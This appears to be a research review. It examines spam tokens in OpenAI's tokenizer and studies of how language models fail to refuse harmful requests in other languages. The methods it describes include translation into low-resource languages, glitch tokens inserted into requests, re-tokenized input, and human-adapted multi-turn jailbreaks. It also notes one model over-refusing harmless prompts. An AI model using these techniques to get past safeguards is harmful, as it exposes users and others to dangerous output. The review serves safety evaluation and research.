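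Someone replying to the report on scheduled tasks claims that Gemini and other companies' models have the same problem. 爱范儿 says that models with clean vocabularies have never had this problem. Neither gives any evidence, and a systematic comparison of the models would be a good test of how much the vocabulary matters.

### Missing control tokens and leftover spam

爱范儿 gives the most detailed explanation. It argues that the model that writes ChatGPT's conversation titles often fails to stop. One of the site's own titles was complete but continued with "#+#+#+#+", almost the same string as in the Japanese log. Another, for a conversation about a comic, continued with English notes about a limit of one to four words, which look like the model's private reasoning. In both cases the model should have ended its output with a control token, but it wrote something else and had to continue from there.

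The tool calls fit this idea if it covers control tokens in general. The model failed to stop after its question about the test plan and failed to write the tokens that separate the parts of a call.

This explains when the error occurs, but not why the output is so often about a lottery. 爱范儿 suggests that the model never learned what the spam tokens mean, groups them together as junk, and picks one when producing meaningless text. Because so many of the tokens in this group are spam, the result is usually an advertisement.

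Fewer than one in 200 tokens in the vocabulary is polluted, so a model that picked tokens at random would almost always produce a harmless piece of a word. The model must therefore favour certain tokens at these points, and some of the wrong ones are nearly right. The Armenian and Telugu words for "commentary" have the correct meaning but are in the wrong language. 爱范儿 found similar cases in titles, such as one about filling in educational qualifications that ended with the beginning of the Armenian word for "level". It also sees a link between "happiness" and "entertainment" in the Sisyphus title, but such links are easy to find afterwards.

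Why the model favours spam depends partly on whether its training data contained any. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its pre-training data did, while several forum commenters and 爱范儿 think that OpenAI had already removed the phrases by then. Before the 2026 incidents, one commenter argued that a model trained on so much Chinese spam would have produced more of it. That was reasonable at the time, but the new logs have weakened the argument. Dominik Lukes, commenting on Language Log in 2024, expected under-trained tokens to do little beyond making the model less efficient in the languages concerned. If the tokens in these logs are under-trained, he underestimated their effects.

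The logs are hard to reconcile with complete removal of the spam from the training data. A model should almost never write tokens that were absent from its training, and it should not have learned which of them share a subject. Yet in the logs, one gambling phrase tends to follow another. The log from GPT-5.2-chat contains 16 different Chinese phrases. According to Gemini's translations, about 14 concern gambling and one is associated with pornography.

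The coherence of the runs is only moderate evidence against complete filtering. Gambling accounts for 59% of the long polluted tokens in this vocabulary, so 16 random picks from that group would include nine or ten gambling phrases. The log has 14, which is noticeably more. But it is a single log, which a user posted because of the gambling phrases, and some of the 16 are too short to be in that group.

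A model might also output tokens that never appeared in its training data. Control tokens are largely absent from ordinary web text too, so after pre-training their output embeddings should point in roughly the same direction as those of other unused tokens. Later training teaches the model to output control tokens at certain points, which could also raise the scores of the unused tokens there. If the model then doesn't output the control token, an unused spam token might be the next most likely choice. Nobody seems to have tested this.

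The embedding norms and translation tests in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* suggest that some spam remained in the training data of gpt-oss. OpenAI says it filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. Such filters would not normally catch lottery advertisements.

If spam did remain in the pre-training data, the pages it came from may explain where it appears in a model's output. A model trained on many pages like the spam-filled news page that Zhang and colleagues examined would learn that slogans often follow a finished text, and might return to that pattern when it fails to stop writing. Similarly, speech-recognition models trained partly on subtitles sometimes write subtitle credits when a recording goes silent. This explanation would fit the chat titles and scheduled tasks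 well, but it is less convincing for the tool calls, where the slogan comes in the middle of a message.

Neither the vocabulary nor the pre-training data explains the timing of these reports. OpenAI had used the same vocabulary for about 20 months before the first one, and its models had misread the spam tokens throughout. Something else must have changed by early 2026, perhaps the software that runs the models or how OpenAI trained them to use control tokens.

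## How well models refuse harmful requests in other languages

To test whether models refuse less reliably outside English, researchers translate a list of harmful requests, usually written in English, send each version to a model and grade the answers. They mainly report the unsafe-response rate, the share of requests that the model answers harmfully.

### The first tests

In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach used Google Translate to translate a standard list of harmful English requests and sent the translations to GPT-4. Requests in low-resource languages got past the model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% in English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) describes this as comparable to the most advanced jailbreaks. The 79% figure counts a request as successful if it worked in at least one of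 several low-resource languages, so the rate for any single language was lower.

Yue Deng and colleagues published a test set called MultiJail in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). It has 315 requests in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when the user was not trying to trick the model. Weak refusals could therefore affect people who write in their own language, as well as attackers who use a translation program.

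*The Language Barrier* (2024) also measured whether answers were relevant to the request. GPT-4's answers were relevant in 80% of cases in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones. Its answers in low-resource languages were also more often harmful, and this combination has complicated grading ever since.

### Single requests to newer models

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small retest with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it answered 35 of 375 requests unsafely (9.3%). The paper credits two more years of multilingual safety training for the drop from 79%.

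That comparison is loose, because the models and requests differ and the two percentages measure different things. If each of the 35 unsafe answers was to a different request, 35 of the 75 requests (47%) drew an unsafe answer in at least one language. If the unsafe answers came from as few requests as possible, the figure would be 11%. The improvement could therefore be much smaller than it looks.

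The evidence for commercial models is better. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) translated MultiJail into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, kept the 47 best-translated requests and sent them to seven models. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of them in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Every model did best in English. The effect of language on harmful answers was not statistically significant, but a test with 47 requests can easily miss a modest difference.

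Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with the 83.49% that Deng's team measured for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. The comparison probably exaggerates the progress, because Deng's team tested the requests both on their own and together with a malicious instruction, and rates above 80% probably come from the second test.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares the safety scores of 14 models on 670 English prompts and on the full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set, on a scale from 0 to 1. English makes up a quarter of the full set, so the average drop in the other three languages is about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the biggest gap, scoring 0.65 in English and about 0.49 in the other languages.

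*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger gap in two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, led by Singapore's, tested the models in ten languages, with human graders for each. An answer was acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10–15% of English.

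The gap between English and other languages also depended on the kind of harm. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages. One scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other about 14 points lower.

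Some open models still comply with many more harmful requests in certain languages than in English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92% in Tajik. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found a smaller drop in safety for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. A second model in that paper kept refusing harmful requests in every language, but it also refused more harmless prompts in the other languages (13.0% to 23.7%) than in English (6.4%).

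### When English is the weaker language

A harmful answer in Swahili may have little to do with Swahili. The model may be careless in general, the request may be one that most models answer, or the translation may be wrong. A team at Stanford University tried to separate these possibilities with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to tell a weak student from a hard question. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, estimate four main quantities:

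- θ, how reliably a model gives safe responses in general
- β, how hard a request is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder a language makes all requests
- τ, how much harder one request is in one language than the other three quantities predict

The probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Two smaller terms complete the formula. δ adjusts a model's safety for a particular language, and α describes how sharply a request separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero.

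Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a request has β = −1, with α = 1 and δ = 0. In English the sum is 2, and the model responds safely 88% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.5, the sum falls to 1.5 and the probability to 82%. If this request also has τ = 1 in that language, the sum is 0.5 and the probability 62%. Most of the drop from 88% to 62% comes from τ, which is specific to this request in that language, but someone who saw only those two percentages would attribute the whole drop to the language.

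The team used MultiJail to test 16 commercial models, most of them at several settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, which gave 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and two human evaluators who checked a sample agreed with 93% and 97% of its grades.

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English, although the researchers had expected models to do worst in the low-resource languages. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Across its configurations, Grok answered harmfully 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

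The 22 configurations come from only six models, four of them versions of Grok. DeepSeek's four configurations are one model at four settings. That model gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages must be small. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from Grok.

Grok's better results in low-resource languages do not seem to come from misunderstanding the requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had another model check Grok's safe responses for signs of misunderstanding, and it found them in only 2.2%. After they corrected for this, Grok still did 6 to 9 percentage points worse in English than in the low-resource languages.

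They also repeated the test on XSafety, a different set of translated requests, and again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in this group, which suggests that the reversal depends on the requests as well as on the model.

The results for τ show that low-resource languages did make some requests harder. After adjustment for the general effect of each language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, so the same request more often got a safe response on one attempt and a harmful one on the next.

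### Counting only requests that a model refuses in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, has a simpler way to separate the effect of translation from a model's general tendency to respond unsafely. He tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages, but counted an unsafe response in another language as a failure only if the model had handled the same request safely in English.

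| | Safe in translation | Harmful in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English (8 requests) | 6 | 2 |
| Harmful in English (2 requests) | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary unsafe-response rate is 20% in English and 30% in translation. The conditional rate uses only the top row, the 8 requests that were answered safely in English. Two of those got harmful responses in translation, so the rate is 25%. In Migone's data, each model's average conditional rate was between 21.9% and 44.4%.

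These percentages are much higher than the gaps in most of the other studies, partly because they measure something different. A conditional rate can only show translation making a model less safe, because it leaves out requests that the model answers harmfully in English but refuses in another language. It would therefore miss a reversal like Grok's. Suppose a model answers 4 of 10 requests harmfully in English. In translation, it refuses those four but answers one of the other six harmfully. Its overall rate of harmful answers falls from 40% to 10%, yet its conditional rate is 1 in 6, or 17%.

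Chance also adds to the rate. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of answering each request harmfully, whatever the language, about a tenth of the requests it first refused will succeed on a second attempt. Repeating the same request in English therefore gives a useful baseline. Chance at this level would still explain less than half of the lowest rate that Migone reports.

The conditional rate is a poor basis for ranking models because each model is graded on a different set of requests. A model that refuses only the most blatant requests in English is tested in other languages on only those requests. Migone calculated the rate in three ways from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank.

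He also found that failures were concentrated in certain language families, and that the families ranked by failure rate in much the same order for most models. But the translations also tended to break down in these families, so the order may partly reflect the translation program. The differences between models in how failures were spread across families remained after all his checks.

The data company Welo Data had published results under nearly the same title in late 2025. Welo Data (2026) states that harmful responses were four to five times as likely in low-resource languages. For hate and discrimination, the rate of unsafe responses was below 10% in English but 40–50% in several other languages. Welo Data says in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) that its automated grader agreed closely with human experts.

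### Longer conversations

Models are much more likely to respond harmfully to a series of harmless-looking messages that gradually approaches a harmful goal than to a single harmful request. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a public collection of successful English jailbreaks, machine-translated them and sent them to the same seven models. They then had native speakers correct the first message and continue the conversation, adapting to the model's replies. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in a harmful response.

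| Language | Automated | Human testers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

In the automated test, the conversations drew harmful answers most often in English. The models gave more irrelevant or meaningless answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, so the lower rates there are probably due more to bad translation than to better safeguards. Using a conversation instead of a single request clearly made more difference than the language did. With single requests, no model except DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language.

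Overall, human testers succeeded in 75.8% of conversations and the automated test in 59.8%, according to the paper's results (its conclusion gives 77.08% and 59.5%). These human and automated rates are not quite comparable. The overall human rate is higher than the 72.1% average of the five human rates in the table, probably because of the large number of Afrikaans conversations. The human testers also used only three of the seven models, which did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model in the automated test.

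Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such a jailbreak succeeds, but their English results are evidence against this. Human testers raised the success rate in English, where nothing needed translating, by 15.3 points, more than they did in isiXhosa or isiZulu. Most of the improvement could therefore come from testers adapting to the model's answers.

*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) ran tests in English and Chinese and found that the rate of unsafe responses rose steadily as a conversation went on.

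### Requests in two languages

People who speak several languages often mix them, but most evaluations translate the whole request. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided each of 190 requests into the instruction to the model and the harmful content it concerns. They wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each request. The few words outside these two parts stayed in English.

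They then compared versions in which only one part was in a foreign language. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the choice of part changed the refusal rate by about 5.3 points in three of four comparisons. None of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For Mistral Small 4, the difference was 13.7 points in Spanish, which remained significant after the correction, and 2.6 points in Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the requests in all nine versions.

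The effect may come from the amount of foreign text, because Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of translated parts but not their length. In Chinese, the harmful content averaged 14.3 characters and the instruction 5.3.

### Why the numbers disagree

Three groups of researchers have tested Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, with very different results. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Minionese* that it failed on 100% of the harmful requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a failure rate of 82.9%. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the model gave unsafe answers to at most 8 of 75 requests, or 10.7%.

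The requests differ, but the main reason is probably the definition of a failure. Ifebi and colleagues count an answer as a failure whenever an automated classifier does not label it a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 harmful requests in Yoruba, gives useful harmful information in response to another 10, and misunderstands the other 80. It fails 90% of the time by this rule, but 10% of the time if only useful harmful information counts.

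Ifebi and colleagues remove answers that are in the wrong language, very short or full of invalid characters, and they report that almost none were. But a fluent answer to a different question passes all these checks. Other teams treat such answers differently.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Confused or irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ifebi and colleagues | Anything except a refusal | Mostly count as failures |
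| Vij and colleagues | Unsafe or irrelevant answers | Count as failures or as "not applicable" |
| Zhang, Patel and colleagues | Answers with usable harmful details | Left out |
| Marx and Dunaiski | Harmful information | Separate category, not counted as harmful |

If confused answers aren't counted as failures, a model can look safe when it merely doesn't understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows this for four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages, but the refusal rate stayed near 25% and the share of failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) similarly finds that apparent safety in Yoruba mostly came from a failure to engage with the request.

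This matters less for stronger models such as Grok, which rarely misunderstood requests in the Stanford study. But a weak model that gives few unsafe responses in a low-resource language may give more once it learns the language better.

Errors in the translated requests also affect the results. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers check 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and the speakers found problems in 11%. One request to "hot-wire a car" had become a request to "warm a car", which a model can safely answer. Such errors explain some extreme cases, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as harmless or mostly harmless, including one from a person who wanted to protect a credit card from criminals.

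Most studies also rely on a language model or classifier to grade the answers. In the exercise led by Singapore, the automated judge's grades differed from human grades on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. The judge's most common error was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. These error rates are about as large as the differences between languages that the exercise measured, so it was important that Vij and colleagues based their results on human grades.

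Judges are more reliable at identifying refusals than at identifying harmful content. In a pilot test, Zhou and colleagues found that changing the judge raised Gemini's measured rate of unsafe responses from 6.4% to 17.4% for the same answers. The two judges agreed 97.9% of the time on whether Gemini had refused.

A judge may also process only part of an answer. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares two programs that detect refusals in ten African languages. The team's own program found more refusals, which the team thinks is partly because it can process longer texts in full. Tokenizers often split African languages into many small tokens, so a token limit can cut off more of an answer in Yoruba than in English. In that case, the judge's tokenizer would affect a model's measured safety.

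### Chinese compared with other languages

The available results for OpenAI's models do not fit the prediction that Chinese, with its many spam tokens, would be among the worst languages for refusing harmful requests. All three GPT models in the Stanford study, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, use the vocabulary with 773 polluted Chinese tokens, yet their failure rates were often highest in Swahili or Javanese. Nobody has counted spam tokens in those two languages, but both put spaces between words, so a single token cannot contain a slogan of several words.

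GPT-5.4-mini's results support the same conclusion. The model apparently uses the same vocabulary, yet it refused almost every request when one or both of the main parts were in Chinese. This is strong evidence about short, direct requests, though the surrounding words were in English. *AIR-BENCH Live* reports nearly the same score for GPT-4o in English (0.56) as in all four of the benchmark's languages together (0.57).

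Models perform slightly worse in Chinese than in English in some safety tests. *Beyond Binary Labels* reports a slightly higher rate of unsafe responses in Chinese for most of the models it tested, and Vij and colleagues found slightly worse results in Mandarin and Japanese. One of the two models in their exercise was Gemma 2, whose vocabulary contains practically no Chinese spam. Vij and colleagues do not say which results belong to which model, so the size of Gemma's gap in Chinese, if it has one, is unknown.

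Models with little Chinese spam in their vocabularies can still be very poor at refusing harmful requests in other languages. Llama 3's vocabulary has six polluted Chinese tokens. In tests by Ifebi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B failed on about 8% of requests in a group of five high-resource languages that includes Chinese, and on over 70% in the two groups of languages with the least text. Some of those failures are confused answers, but a difference this large is hard to connect with Chinese spam.

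The longest Bengali tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary are ordinary words, and the evidence on how well models refuse in Bengali is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B refused 80.6% of unsafe prompts in Bengali, compared with 97.5% in English, while Grok gave unsafe responses less often in Bengali than in any other language tested. These results do not show whether GPT-4o refuses reliably in Bengali, because its vocabulary and training differ from those of Llama and Grok.

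Spam tokens could still have a small effect in Chinese. Chinese has far more training text than Swahili or Javanese, which may help models refuse well enough to hide some of the damage from these tokens. A fair test would compare models that differ only in vocabulary.

None of these evaluations does that or relates its failure rates to the number of tokens per word or to spam tokens in the requests. *Minionese* comes closest with transliteration, which changes the tokens by writing a language in a different script. But transliteration also makes the text unfamiliar, so it can't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

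In the Stanford team's formula, a tokenizer that handled a whole language badly would affect γ if many models shared the problem, or δ if only some did. Training text and safety training would affect the same two terms, so the tokenizer's effect would be difficult to separate from theirs. A spam token that made one Chinese request harder only for GPT models would be even more difficult to find, because τ has a single value for all 61 configurations.

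## Whether tokens or training explain weaker refusals

Weak refusals outside English could come from the tokens or from the training. A vocabulary with odd entries, or with too few entries for a language, might encode a harmful request in a form that the model's safety training doesn't cover. Alternatively, the model's training may have included little text in the language and few harmful requests in it. Most languages with weak refusals have both problems, so comparing languages can't separate their effects. An experiment has to change either the tokens or the training and keep everything else the same.

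### Glitch tokens and unsafe answers

In 2024, Li and colleagues listed toxic output among the effects of glitch tokens, based on a single example. They gave text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, a string of question marks and other symbols, and it replied with an insult. The string contained no harmful request for the model to refuse. Answers to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, against 59 for normal tokens, but the team didn't compare how often the answers were offensive. Their prompts also supplied the first words of each answer, such as "Of course!", to keep safety training from interfering with the test. The study therefore can't show how glitch tokens affect refusals.

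In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues report a much larger effect. They found that glitch tokens readily get past safety training, and that a token found in one model can also work on models with other tokenizers. Editing the glitch tokens' embeddings cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. But their later paper describes this edit as targeting unsafe behaviour directly. If so, part of the drop may come from pushing the model towards refusal rather than from removing a fault in the token.

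That later paper, *GlitchPatch*, has a better test of cause. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. They then replaced the glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe answer.

| Model | With the glitch token | Same text, ordinary tokens |
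|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Average | 23.4 | 6.1 |

The text and the model are the same in both columns, so the strangeness of the string can't explain the difference. The researchers also chose the replacements by how well the models could repeat, spell and count them, without looking at refusals. This is good evidence that the token itself can weaken a refusal.

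The effect may be somewhat larger than the table suggests, because some glitch tokens had no usable replacement and stayed in the requests. In the team's other tests, 78% to 90% of the tokens had replacements. If 15% of the requests kept their glitch token and still drew unsafe answers 23.4% of the time, they would account for about 3.5 of the remaining 6.1 points.

The experiment has no condition without a glitch token, so it doesn't show whether 6.1% is the models' normal rate for these requests. It also doesn't show what happens when an ordinary token gets the same treatment. *GlitchPatch* claims to follow the earlier paper's protocol, but its starting rate is 23.4% rather than 96.36%. The two papers tested different models, and the earlier figure may come from tokens or prompts selected for their effect. The lower figure is the safer guide to a typical glitch token because it comes from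 a random sample of tokens.

Even if the effect is real and this large, it explains little of the gap between languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured a refusal rate of 87.9% in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, a drop of 44 percentage points. In the *GlitchPatch* test, a glitch token raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 17 points. If 2% of requests contained one, roughly the share the *GlitchPatch* team found in standard test questions, the overall rate of unsafe answers would rise by about a third of a point. Glitch tokens may be more common in other languages, but even one in every request would add only about 17 points.

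This comparison is rough, since the models differ and an unsafe answer isn't the same as a missing refusal. Several glitch tokens in one request might also have a larger effect than one. But only a very large error could account for the difference between a third of a point and 44 points.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of spam tokens. Tang and colleagues drew from all the glitch tokens they had found and don't give separate results for each language. Qwen's vocabulary has little Chinese spam and Llama's has almost none, so very few of the tested tokens can have been casino slogans. Zhengyang Geng's unpublished 2024 tests did use spam tokens, but they are not known to have included a comparison.

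### The same text cut in other ways

A tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows many other ways to cut it. The word "time" has three gaps between its letters, each of which can be cut or not, giving 2³ = 8 versions if all the pieces are in the vocabulary. A model trains almost entirely on the standard version. Feeding it another version changes the tokens but not the text, the language or the training.

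Brian Zheng and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to follow instructions handle such cuts well in English. They suspected that this ability comes from the later stages of training, in which models learn to answer users fluently however their text is cut.

Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, extended the test to 27 languages and six tasks, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. They changed how whole prompts were split into tokens in two ways. One was to choose at random from all possible splits, averaging the results over five random choices, and the other was to split the text into single characters. The drops in the table are relative, so a drop of 50% would halve the accuracy.

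| Model | Accuracy with the standard cut | Drop with random cuts | Drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

How a text is split into tokens affects some models much more than others. Larger models are affected slightly less. Among three Qwen3 models, the drop on one set of reading questions shrank from 14.6% in the smallest to 10.8% in the largest.

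Random cuts usually produce more tokens than the standard one, so the longer input could explain the loss. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one of the tasks using only cuts that gave a token count within 5% of the standard. Most of the loss remained, so the position of the cuts has an effect of its own.

English was affected comparatively little, and the languages that tokenizers normally cut into more pieces tended to be affected more. But in a separate test of matching sentences with their translations, performance fell more in the major European languages than in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and it fell most in Thai. The main results leave out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, because Qwen's tokenizer already cuts them almost into single characters, which leaves hardly anything to recut.

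These results show that a model does worse when text is split in ways it never saw in training, but not that it does worse because its usual pieces are small. Bengali text sent to Qwen is split into the same small pieces as the Bengali in its training data. The test measures how much a model depends on familiar tokens. That makes it comparable to the case of a faulty spam token, which the model never learned to use properly, but not to an ordinary sentence in a language that is usually split into small pieces.

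The tasks also don't directly measure safety. Ghosh and Jyothi cite 2025 work by Renato Geh and colleagues, which showed, only in English, that specially selected cuts can weaken refusals without changing the text. Because a search for harmful cuts finds the worst case, it doesn't show how often a tokenizer's own cuts weaken refusals.

### Why tokens per word can't settle it

If splitting words into more tokens weakens refusals, languages with more tokens per word should have lower refusal rates, and they probably do. But the training explanation predicts the same pattern.

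A language with little text on the web gets few BPE merges, so its words are split into more tokens. The model is also trained on less text in that language, so it understands the language less well, and its refusals are weaker because safety training is likely to include fewer examples in it. Tokens per word and refusals could therefore be almost perfectly correlated even if splitting words had no effect on refusals.

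Swahili uses Latin letters, so a tokenizer can build its words from pieces that also serve English and Spanish. Sinhala has its own script, in which every character takes three bytes, so it probably needs more tokens per word. Yet Qwen2.5-7B refused only 22.9% of harmful requests in Swahili and 41.4% in Sinhala, according to Aziz and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B did about equally badly in both languages, while Gemma 2 9B refused more in Swahili (86.2%) than in Sinhala (67.0%). If tokens per word were the main cause of weaker refusals, the three models should at least agree on which of these languages is worse.

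Two languages are far too few to rule anything out. Adding the amount of training text to the analysis would help, but developers rarely publish it by language. Aziz and colleagues instead use each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, which they describe as a coarse stand-in. Because it doesn't fully capture the true amount, some of the effect of training text could still be mistaken for an effect of tokens per word.

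Comparing requests within one language avoids much of this, because the total amount of training text in that language is the same for all of them. Ghosh and Jyothi did something similar in English for their recutting test. After accounting for whether the model had answered a question correctly with the standard cut, they found that tokens per word helped predict whether it would answer correctly with other cuts. Their coefficient of −1.11 means that each extra token per word multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(−1.11), or about 0.33.

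The same analysis would work for refusals, with a few hundred harmful requests in Amharic or Thai. It wouldn't be perfect either, because the words split into many tokens within a language are mostly rare ones, and a model may fail to recognise a rare word as dangerous because it has seldom seen it in training. The only way to rule out this explanation is to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers.

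### What a refusal direction is

Another way to look for the cause is to examine the model's internal state when it fails to refuse. If bad tokens had made the request unreadable, that state should show no sign that the request was harmful.

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which carries information about the token and the text before it. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in English depends largely on one direction in these activations. Removing that direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

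Researchers find such a direction by subtracting averages. Aziz and colleagues recorded the activation h(x) at the last token of each request x and averaged it separately over harmful and harmless requests. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / ‖average for harmful − average for harmless‖

A request's score is the dot product h(x) · v, which is high if the request's activation lies towards the harmful side. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example.

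| Requests | Average activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, English | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Harmless, English | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Harmful, Swahili | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Harmless, Swahili | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

The English averages differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 6, it will refuse a typical harmful request in English but answer one in Swahili. The Swahili scores still separate harmful from harmless requests very well, and a threshold of 3 would sort them correctly.

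### Recognising harm and acting on it

Aziz and colleagues argue that real models fail in much this way. They computed a direction from ten high-resource languages and applied it to 13 others in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They report the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. It was above 0.85 for most combinations of language and model, and well above the chance level of 0.5 even for the worst. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on average, as in the example.

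They then changed the activations to test whether this would change how often the models refused. Removing the direction in the middle layers cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although these languages needed more of it than English or French did.

Adding the direction to every request would make a model refuse harmless ones too. The team therefore trained a small classifier on the activations, using the ten high-resource languages and 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. They added the direction only when the classifier flagged a request as harmful. Refusals of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%.

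The most striking case is Amharic in Qwen, where the unmodified model refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful request than a harmless one. Yet the classifier, using only Qwen's activations, labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests as harmful. Qwen's tokenizer therefore preserves enough of the meaning of Amharic text for the network to represent most of these requests as harmful.

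Adding the direction raised Qwen's refusals in Amharic only to 32.2%, so a low score on this direction isn't the whole problem. The scores also don't mean the same thing in every language. With a classifier trained only on high-resource languages, Llama was worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than without one, and it improved only after researchers added examples from the target language.

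The paper's title also draws too sharp a distinction between failures of action and failures of representation. The direction used as evidence of recognition also drives refusal, so a low score on it could equally well indicate weak recognition. The experiments do show that the information is present and that a modest adjustment can put much of it to use.

Ifebi and colleagues tried to measure recognition and refusal separately. They computed their refusal direction from English requests that a model had refused and ones it had answered. To measure recognition, they trained a separate classifier on the activations for each language and layer. In their mid-to-low-resource group (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), the classifiers still detected harm with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models often failed to refuse. The researchers conclude that the signal exists but is too weak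 to trigger a refusal. So far, this agrees with Aziz and colleagues.

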